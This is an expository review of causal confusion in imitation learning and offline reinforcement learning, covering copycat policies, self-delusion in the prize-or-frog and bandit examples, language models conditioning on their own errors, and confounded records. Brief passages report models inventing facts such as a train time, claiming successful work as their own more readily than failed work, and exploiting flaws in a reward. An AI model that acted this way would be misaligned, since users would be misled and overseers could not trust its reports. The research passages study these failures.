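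Researchers compared how predictable imitators' and demonstrators' actions were in six simulated robot tasks. For each policy, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict in every task, and in Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth of the demonstrator's. Imitators tended to perform worse the more their predictability exceeded the demonstrator's. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent.

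Wen and colleagues' remedy trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns the recent observations into a set of features, from which the imitator chooses its action. An adversary is trained to recover the previous action from those features, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. The correct next action usually resembles the previous one, so erasing every trace of the previous action would also remove information the imitator needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the encoder is trained to remove only what the two actions don't share. A separate penalty limits how much information the features carry overall. The table gives the rewards in three of the tasks.

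| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Graph search of de Haan and colleagues, 100 trials | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Adversarial method of Wen and colleagues | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The graph search did badly here. Wen and colleagues think this was because it could not separate the many inputs into distinct variables. Their method uses only recordings, but someone has to know in advance that the previous action is causing the problem. The method also gave no significant benefit when the input was images.

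Held-out error can be misleading, as another result from Hopper shows. An imitator trained with the adversary but without the penalty on information had more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the demonstrator's next action, yet its reward was more than twice as high (683 versus 293).

### Confounding or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that imitators learn to depend on past actions but reject the causal explanation. In the experiments they examined, no confounder was hidden from the learner, so P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X). Plain behavior cloning would learn to ignore the brake light if it had unlimited data on every combination of inputs and a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's policy.

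They blame limited data, models that are too simple, and feedback from the imitator's actions to its inputs. The brake-light example shows how these work together. Frames with a hazard ahead and the light still off make up 0.9 percent of the recordings, so a model can get nearly all of them wrong and still have a low average error. But once the imitator has failed to brake, every frame shows a hazard with the light off until the hazard clears. On this view, causal confusion is a severe case of covariate shift, where the errors are concentrated in the situations that the imitator's mistakes make common.

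This diagnosis leads to a different remedy. Instead of looking for the true causes, Spencer and colleagues propose to weight each recorded example by

(how often the imitator reaches this state) / (how often the demonstrator reached it)

A simulator can supply the numerator without more help from the demonstrator. Frames with a hazard and no light would then count for much more in training. The method can't work for states the demonstrator never visited, because there are no examples to reweight.

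Spencer and colleagues couldn't demonstrate much benefit from it, since plain cloning already did well on the standard tasks. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, compared with the demonstrator's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with 3,554. They also repeated experiments from papers that had found cloning weak, including de Haan and colleagues', and report that it gave reasonable results with better optimization and different models. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that extra inputs hurt because each added variable, such as speed or past commands, spreads the same recordings over more combinations, which makes the car likelier to end up in one that the data barely covers.

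The two accounts differ on what happens as the data grows. If the camera shows every hazard, an imitator with enough examples will learn that the light adds nothing, because the driver brakes at hazards whether it is on or off. But the driver may also react to something the car can't detect. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a horn, which a car without a microphone would miss. The light is then the best evidence in the recordings of what the driver heard. If horns come and go like the hazards in the earlier example, the driver brakes in 1 percent of frames with the light off and 90 percent of frames with it on, and more data will not change these figures. A car that follows them will brake about as often as the driver did, but at the wrong times. Spencer and colleagues concede that such a hidden confounder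 would cause failures even with unlimited data.

An experiment could therefore separate the accounts by adding varied data and using a more flexible model while keeping the inputs the same. If the failure fades, limited data was the cause. If it persists, the researchers could add whatever the demonstrator knew and the imitator didn't, and see whether the failure goes away. Letting the imitator learn by acting is less informative. De Haan and colleagues tried GAIL, a method that does this, and found no significant difference in Hopper between training with and without the previous action. Either account would explain that result, because the imitator's practice both covers the new states and breaks the link between the light and the hazard.

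The evidence is mixed. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, imitators that received the previous action caught up once they had many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, stalled cars became more common as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours. But all of that data came from one small town, and more hours of similar driving don't supply the missing combinations. In addition, the demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, which a camera image may not show. Wen and colleagues' demonstrators likewise had information about speeds and forces that their imitators lacked. So neither result shows whether there was a hidden confounder.

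Spencer and colleagues have the better explanation for tasks where researchers added the previous action by hand and hid nothing. That explanation may not apply to recordings of people, who often act on things that no sensor captured. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) constructs a task with this kind of hidden information. A four-legged robot has to find its way through a windy maze, and the imitator can't observe which way the robot's body is facing. It has a compass, but the wind disturbs the reading. Imitators that use the compass learn to turn into walls when the wind changes. The causal methods exclude the compass and learn to navigate by position, joint angles and velocities.

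### Asking people what they were responding to

A robot can also fail to learn the right cause because the demonstrations never separate it from something else. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the cup is at position c along the counter and the bowl is always 20 centimeters to its left, at b = c − 20. The hand should go to c, but every rule of the form

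hand = (1 − v) × c + v × (b + 20)

fits the demonstrations perfectly, whatever the value of v. If someone later moves the bowl 10 centimeters while the cup stays put, a robot with v = 0.5 will miss the cup by 5 centimeters. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't determine v. Spencer and colleagues' guarantee for unlimited data doesn't apply either, because it requires data on every combination.

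In CIVIL, the person shows the robot what matters by sticking small printed markers on the relevant objects and describing what they are doing in words such as "pick up the cup". Placing the markers took users less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making task. The markers give the robot the positions that its internal features should encode. A separate vision model finds the objects the person mentioned, and the software blacks out everything else in the images. After the policy has learned from these masked images, a second network learns to produce the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

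The researchers tested this in a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right side of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the five alternatives, including plain cloning, succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. The gap was smaller at familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and the others more than 50 percent. Part of CIVIL's advantage may come from additional data, because it also trained on an equal number of randomly arranged scenes that were labeled with the block's position but didn't show what the robot should do.

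People also reveal what matters to them by where they look. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people who played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each frame they made a map of where the person was looking, with fainter and wider spots for the moments just before and after. They then added a penalty to the usual cloning loss:

total loss = cloning loss + λ × (difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map)

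The activity map shows which parts of the image affect the network's final visual layer most, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The eye tracker is needed only during training.

Averaged over the games, the gaze penalty raised scores by 13.0 percent compared with plain cloning, and by 27.1 percent when the screen also displayed the previous action. In the driving simulator, the gains were 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The abstract's figure of 179 percent compares the method's gain with the gains of rival methods, so it isn't an improvement in the score. The penalty reduced the confusion but didn't remove it. In the game Qbert, displaying the previous action lowered plain cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and the penalty raised it to 5,840, recovering less than half of the loss.

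The method assumes that people don't look at misleading things, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. A driver who glances at the dashboard would weaken the signal. The researchers also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A gaze map can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen, but an imitator can infer the previous action from the movement of the objects the person is watching.

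Pfrommer and colleagues ask people for nothing beyond the original demonstrations. They vary the starting state at random and record what the demonstrator does. The imitator can safely ignore an observation if no part of the starting state is statistically linked to both that observation and the demonstrator's later actions. Under their assumptions, the procedure never discards a true cause, although it may keep nuisance variables. Like the graph search, it needs observations that separate into distinct variables. It doesn't address hidden confounders. They tried it on two simple control tasks.

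Recent work on robots that learn from corrections has run into a related problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the module learns the difference between the two actions:

correction = operator's action − model's intended action

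The robot then carries out the model's action plus the learned correction. If the module receives the model's intended action as input, it can cancel that action exactly, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that training with this input is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, so they give the module only the size of the intended action.

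In a simulated task where the robot places a soft pad on a target, the pretrained model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time. Adding a module that received the intended action lowered success to 40.0 percent, while adding a module that didn't receive it raised success to 95.0 percent. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, two hours of corrections raised success from 10.0 to 53.3 percent, while retraining the whole model on two hours of corrections raised it to 20.0 percent. The real-robot figures come from only ten attempts with each of three plugs.

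Guo and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, but it differs from the brake light case because the model's intended action isn't a side effect of what the operator does. A module with enough takeovers to learn from could clone the operator successfully, so limited data is a large part of the problem, as Spencer and colleagues argued for the earlier cases. Guo and colleagues regard all these failures as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Apart from querying an expert, as DAgger does, each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

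## Models that take their own actions as evidence

A model's own past actions can also mislead it when it imitates a demonstrator who knew something it doesn't. If a driver in a recording slows down on a road that looks clear, the model can infer that the driver has heard a forecast of ice. The same inference fails when the model is driving, because it hasn't heard the forecast. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road. In this error, called *self-delusion*, the model treats an action it generated as evidence about hidden facts, as if an informed demonstrator had chosen it.

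*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a game called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert is told which box contains the prize and always opens it. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box the player opens, and o what the player finds in it.

A model learns from many recordings of a and o, but never observes θ. In the recordings the expert opens each box half the time and always wins, so the model learns that

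P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = 1/2

P(o = prize | a) = 1

Both are correct predictions about the expert. Now the model plays, and samples box 1 from P(a). If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had happened to sample that one. Its true chance of winning is 1/2, which is what the calculation gives if the choice counts as an intervention. Setting a from outside cuts the arrow from θ to a, so the choice leaves the probability of θ where it was:

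P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = 1/2

The general formulas for the probability of θ after an action and its outcome differ by a single factor. (The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all values of θ.)

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It is informative about θ only if whoever chose a knew θ, so the intervention formula omits it. The outcome factor is in both formulas because the contents of an open box are good evidence no matter who opened it.

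### Repeated choices

In prize-or-frog, a single look inside a box ends the delusion, but it can last much longer when outcomes are noisy. Ortega and colleagues' next example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 percent of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

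Suppose the imitator first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a loss is a third as likely on the best arm as on any other. An imitator that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies these two ratios, so the losing pull doubles the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to each other arm.

| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Chance of pulling arm 3 next |
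|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| After a loss, with the pull treated as evidence | 33% | 27% |
| After a loss, with the pull treated as an intervention | 8% | 14% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of twenty pulls under each rule. When the imitator treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games. In one of those, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every game. Three games are only an illustration, but when Vuorio and colleagues trained a neural network with memory on unlimited fresh demonstrations of this game, the resulting clone closely matched the self-deluding rule and did much worse than the expert. More data could not have helped, because the clone had already learned the expert's recordings correctly.

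For a sequence of decisions, the imitator should choose its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. An easy way to sample from this is to draw one value of θ according to its current probability and then do what the expert would do if that value were true. After seeing the outcome, the imitator updates the probabilities and draws again. This procedure is *Thompson sampling*, a well-known way to balance trying new options against using those that have worked. Ortega and colleagues arrive at it simply by treating past actions as interventions, and the resulting policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions. It may not be the fastest way to learn θ, as Vuorio and colleagues point out, because it never chooses an action just for the information.

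Using this rule requires knowing the causal structure. If a host secretly put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the recordings would look exactly as they did before, with players opening each box half the time and always winning. But the choice would now determine where the prize is, so P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) would be 1, and a model that sampled box 1 would be right to expect a prize. No one could distinguish the two games from recordings of a and o, however many there were, even if the recordings also included θ.

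### How an imitator can learn the right rule

A model doesn't need to calculate with interventions explicitly if its training data has the right form. Ortega and colleagues use two kinds of training signal. For observations, the model predicts what will happen next and is scored on what actually happens, which they call *factual teaching*. For actions, they use *counterfactual teaching*:

1. The model gives a probability to each action that the expert might take.
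2. It samples an action from these probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows θ, states what they would have done.
4. The training algorithm scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's answer, discards that answer and continues from the model's own action.

The gambling machine shows why this works. In some training games, the model has just pulled arm 3 and lost. The model didn't know which arm was best, so it pulled arm 3 equally often whichever arm that was. Losses on arm 3 are three times as common when it is not the best, so it is the best in one in thirteen of these games. The expert therefore names arm 3 with probability 1/13 × 0.6 + 12/13 × 0.1, or 14 percent, which is the correct figure in the table. In the expert's own recordings, arm 3 is the best in a third of the games that begin with a losing pull on it, so a clone learns a probability of 27 percent.

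DAgger collects the same kind of data, but to prevent compounding errors. An imitator that predicted the demonstrator perfectly would have little need of the data for that purpose. Ortega and colleagues stress that when there is a hidden variable, the bias remains no matter how much data the learner has or how flexible it is.

Recordings alone are a poor substitute for the expert's answers. If the recorded expert pulled arm 2 and the model samples arm 4, the recording doesn't show the reward arm 4 would have given. The game can't continue with another recording that starts on arm 4 either, because arm 4 is more often the best arm in those recordings. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

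Vuorio and colleagues solved this problem under strong assumptions. They assumed that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording, and that each recording is long enough for every action to occur in every state many times. Each recording then shows both how its environment responds and how the expert behaves in it. The imitator can compare the outcomes of its own actions with the outcomes of the same actions in each recording, ignoring how often the expert chose those actions, and copy the experts whose environments match its own. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length.

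Their practical method instead lets the imitator experiment while a network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. The imitator doesn't know the hidden variable, so its actions contain no extra clues about it and the network has to rely on outcomes. The researchers then run this network on the expert's recordings and train a policy to copy the expert given the inferred value.

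The tests used a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. The experts knew the hidden facts. Plain behavioral cloning did much worse than an imitator that was given those facts, while DAgger quickly approached that imitator's performance in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. It needs access to the environment but not the expert, and it doesn't teach the imitator to recover from situations missing from the demonstrations.

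Vuorio and colleagues deliberately made these environments noisy, because self-delusion is worst when the expert's actions are predictable and outcomes are noisy. If the best arm paid out 99 percent of the time and the others 1 percent, a losing pull would cut the odds that the pulled arm was the best to about 6 percent of their previous value, even if the imitator wrongly counted its own pull as evidence. The problem disappears if the imitator observes θ, if no hidden variable affects both the expert's actions and what follows, or if the observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

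(Policies that condition on a desired result, such as a high total reward, can delude themselves in a similar way, since choosing the goal reveals nothing about the world either.)

### What a better-informed demonstrator never shows

Even an imitator that treats its past actions correctly can make poor choices. Suppose players of prize-or-frog can pay a small fee to look inside a box first. The expert never pays because it doesn't need to, so an imitator never pays either. The imitator correctly assigns a probability of 1/2 to finding the prize, but still opens a box at random.

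The AI researcher Leo Gao describes this problem in a post titled *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. If h is something the human knew and the model doesn't, a perfect clone chooses action x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

Sampling from this is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as confidently as a person who had observed it. The clone also asks questions only as often as the human did, although it needs the answers more. In principle, developers could put everything the human knew into the model's input, but people rely on a lot that nobody writes down. Nothing in the model's output shows when something is missing. Gao blamed this missing information for some of the facts made up by GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models.

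The mismatch can also occur when a model knows more than its demonstrator, and the model then wastes time on questions whose answers it already has. It can occur, too, when both have the same information but differ in ability. For example, a person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model trained to imitate them will seldom use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

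### Language models and their own words

A language model observes words and also acts by writing them. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves. In human writing, someone who replies "11:40" has usually looked it up. A model trained on such writing can produce "11:40" just because it is a plausible time. If it then reads its own reply as it would read a person's, it will continue as someone who knew the timetable would, perhaps by advising the user to be at the station by 11:30. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, the model would not treat its own "11:40" as evidence about the timetable, but it would still treat what the user said as evidence.

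In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply, although they could evidently do the arithmetic.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap by 89.3 percent. Retraining on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced it by 76.0 percent. Words that introduce a correction are rare in the usual datasets for training assistants, and the typical example has none. This fits the theory fairly well. People who write example answers generally know the answer, so their text contains few mistakes that they later retract, and a model that continues such text has little evidence that what it has just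 written is wrong.

But tests with inserted mistakes exaggerate how often this matters. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors came from a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Many of the rest may have been too hard for the models to catch.

A model's past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn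 100.

Larger models handled a long but correct history better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters remained sensitive to errors in it. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that models produce the most likely continuation of the text so far, which after many wrong answers is another wrong answer. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, θ would be the competence of whoever is writing. But the prompt contained everything needed to do the sums, so the model did not lack a fact that a demonstrator knew. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that a counter that only goes up by one at each step stays accurate under conditions where the running total does not.

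Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do much better. In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning itself. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that nine open models had all solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, inserted text such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong step, and let the model continue eight times.

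In most conditions, the models solved nearly every problem in a majority of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early insertions did more damage than late ones. Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no". A false fact lengthened the reasoning by between 11 and 66 percent in eight of the models and almost fivefold in the ninth.

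The most harmful change was having another model reword the reasoning so far without altering its content. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any false statement did. The rewording had removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. This suggests that they use their own text as evidence of what kind of writer they are continuing.

The recoveries are impressive, but self-delusion would be weak here anyway because a model can check a false mathematical fact against the problem, just as a player can look inside the box. The experiment doesn't show what happens after a model writes down a train time that it can't check against its input.

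### Telling their own words from inserted ones

A model that reads both its own words and those of better-informed people has to treat them differently, so it must be able to tell them apart. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into its side of the conversation, and later asked the model whether any of its side had come from another source. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning.

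Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the text as someone else's, and sometimes identified it and went along with it anyway. Some of the clues were superficial. In records of programming tasks, hidden formatting tags showed that messages came from another model, and some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change.

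There is some evidence that models also use their internal activity from before a reply to judge whether they intended it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, replaced the reply with a random word such as "bread", and asked whether they had meant it. They usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey added the internal activity pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 became much more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

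Models' predictions provide less direct evidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the uncertainty of five models' next-word predictions on answers to the same questions. Every model's predictions were less uncertain on its own answers than on another model's. The original version of one model, before it was trained as an assistant, showed almost no difference.

When a model becomes less uncertain after writing something, this could be self-delusion, but it could also be entirely reasonable, and measuring its uncertainty isn't enough to tell which. G. and Lindsey found that when asked to think of a food and describe it, assistant models tend to settle on one before writing the first word. A model that has chosen haggis is right to expect more about haggis, because its choice decides the topic, as the player's choice decides where the prize is in the game with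 the secret host. But if a model writes that a train leaves at 11:40, that gives it no reason to be more certain of the time, because its choice doesn't decide when the train leaves.

None of these experiments includes a closer test of the theory, in which a model guesses a fact it cannot know and then estimates how likely the guess is to be right. If the model treats its words as interventions, its estimate should match the probability it gave that fact before guessing, and should rise only when the same statement comes from someone informed.

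### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the histories contain actions that the model chose without knowing θ, as in counterfactual teaching, but the reward depends on the true θ. After a losing pull on arm 3, that arm is the best one in only one of every thirteen training games, so a policy that keeps pulling it earns less. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pay for a look inside the box, which imitating the expert would never teach it.

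The experiments on language models are consistent with this argument but don't confirm it. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why the Qwen3 reasoning models resisted a history of errors. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or each new turn may depend less on what came before because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning isn't the only method that works, since Tsui got a large improvement from ordinary training on examples of corrections. G. and Lindsey likewise found that, in one family of models, lower uncertainty on a model's own text first appeared after supervised training on example answers, though reinforcement learning later strengthened it.

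The benefit depends on the reward. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then guessing the train time never lowers the model's score and sometimes raises it. A reward that deducts points for confident mistakes would favor looking up the time or admitting ignorance, provided that whoever checks the answer has the timetable. Gao expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration for this reason, but warned that a model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward. He suggested looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to a model's confidence and large for other changes to its behavior. The usual penalty, which keeps a model close to the clone it started from, treats both kinds of change alike.

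## Estimating from human records what other actions would have done

Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate, without new trials, what would have happened if people had acted differently. The estimates can go wrong because the records contain too few examples of an action, or because people chose it for reasons that nobody wrote down. The remedies for a lack of examples don't help with unrecorded reasons.

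### Why untried actions look better than they are

Most methods estimate a function Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. *Q-learning* works through the records one step at a time. If someone in state s took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the algorithm makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

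α sets how far each step moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The maximum runs over every possible action a′ in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. For those actions, Q is a guess that a neural network extrapolates from other situations.

Suppose ten actions in s′ are all worth 5, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 6.5. The update passes this overestimate on to the estimated value of the earlier action, and further updates carry it back to the actions before that. The policy then picks the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be the most overestimated.

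Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. An agent that can practice will try an overvalued action, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate, but a learner with only a fixed set of records never gets that correction.

The researchers demonstrated the effect with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Two agents learned at the same time from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the learner received a million steps from an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert didn't take, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Here the search for high values leads the policy directly to the worst estimates, whereas a cloned policy reaches unfamiliar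 states through small accidental errors that compound.

### Constraints and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that someone took in state s′. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the environment has no randomness and the records contain whole trajectories, the resulting policy does at least as well as the recorded people did, starting from any state they visited.

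A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the practical version, called BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q. The method is close to behavior cloning with a single proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning with very many proposals and unlimited adjustment. When the data came from an expert whose actions were random 30 percent of the time and noisy otherwise, BCQ did much better than the recorded behavior.

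*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, lowers the estimated values instead of restricting the actions. In the method that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the network minimizes

λ × (average Q of the actions the policy would choose − average Q of the recorded actions) + usual error

The usual error measures how far Q is from satisfying the Q-learning update. Levine and colleagues explain that this term holds the values of recorded actions in place, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of other actions. If λ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. The required λ shrinks as the data grows, and with unlimited data any positive λ is enough. On several datasets of human behavior, CQL was the only method tested that did better than cloning.

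In a problem with a single decision, and ignoring sampling error, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy by

λ × Σ π(a) × (π(a) / π_human(a) − 1)

The sum is zero for a policy that copies the records and grows as the policy favors actions that people rarely took.

Many newer methods keep the same idea but represent the policy differently. Earlier policies often used a Gaussian distribution, which describes a single cluster of similar actions and so fits poorly when drivers sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Diffusion and flow models, which gradually turn random noise into an action, can represent both. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) describes one such method, flow Q-learning, which clones the recorded behavior with a flow model and then distills it into a policy that produces an action in one step.

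Researchers now test such methods mainly on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, because by 2024 the best methods had little room left to improve on the older D4RL tasks, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026). A newer method, *Q-Flow* (2026), beats flow Q-learning on OGBench by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

Overestimation is still a problem. In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026), adaptive pessimism lowered a normalized measure of overestimation from 0.380 to 0.165 and raised the success rate from 49.0 to 51.5 percent. Strengthening fixed pessimism also reduced overestimation, but eventually made the policy worse.

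### When doctors treat the sickest patients

Pessimism about rare actions doesn't help when the records are misleading about common ones. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild cases of a disease, and its doctors give a treatment mostly to patients with severe cases.

| | Share the doctors treat | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 90% | 60% | 40% |
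| Mild cases | 10% | 95% | 90% |

The treatment helps both groups. But suppose that the doctors judge severity at the bedside and don't record it. Nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, and nine in ten untreated patients are mild ones, so the records show these survival rates:

treated: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%

untreated: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%

A learner that maximizes estimated survival would treat no one, with an estimated survival rate of 85 percent. The actual rate would be 65 percent, compared with 77.5 percent if everyone were treated and 74.25 percent under the doctors' own decisions.

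More records would only make the figures of 63.5 and 85 percent more precise. BCQ would allow either choice, because the doctors treat half of all patients and the records contain plenty of examples of both. For CQL, the sum in the formula above is 1 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 1, whether the policy is to treat everyone or no one. CQL therefore subtracts the same amount from both policies and leaves them in the wrong order.

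If the doctors had recorded severity, the learner could have compared 60 with 40 percent and 95 with 90 percent, and it would have treated everyone.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, tested whether CQL could cope with a hidden confounder in Hopper. The demonstrator received all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the learner didn't receive the angle of the thigh joint. An ordinary agent that practiced without this measurement performed less than half as well as one that had it. Extra rewards based on CQL's value estimates from the demonstrator's records didn't solve the problem. However, the missing measurement would make the task harder even without confounding, so the drop in performance doesn't measure confounding alone.

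### Records that fit opposite conclusions

No algorithm could work out the right policy from the hospital's records alone. A second hospital, where doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, would produce identical records if every patient there had a 63.5 percent chance of surviving with treatment and an 85 percent chance without it. Treatment saves lives at the first hospital but would lower survival at the second.

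Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that human records can fail to determine what other actions would have done, with or without hidden confounding. If people always take action 0, their records are compatible with any effect of action 1. The confounded case resembles the prize-or-frog game, where the records are the same with or without the secret host but an uninformed player's results differ.

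The paper, from August 2026, also calculates how far this ignorance can lower the learner's expected score below the best policy's, a difference called *regret*. The theorem assumes that the learner can't run trials but knows the exact probabilities in the records, as if it had unlimited data, and knows how to score each outcome. For the imitators in the comparison, Yu also assumes that their models can represent those probabilities and that training finds the best fit.

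The people in the records always took action 0, which scores 1/2. Action 1 scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p has a regret of

(1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second.

The larger of these two regrets is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are 1/4, so no learner can guarantee a regret below 1/4 from the records alone. An imitator never takes action 1, and its regret can be 1/2. One trial of action 1 identifies the environment, and the learner can then achieve zero regret.

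The figure for imitators also applies to *world-action models*, which first predict what will happen next, for example as a video, and then infer an action that goes with it. This looks like planning. But a model that learns both parts only from demonstrations, and samples its predicted futures in proportion to their learned probabilities, behaves like a clone, because

Σ P(future | history) × P(action | history, future) = P(action | history)

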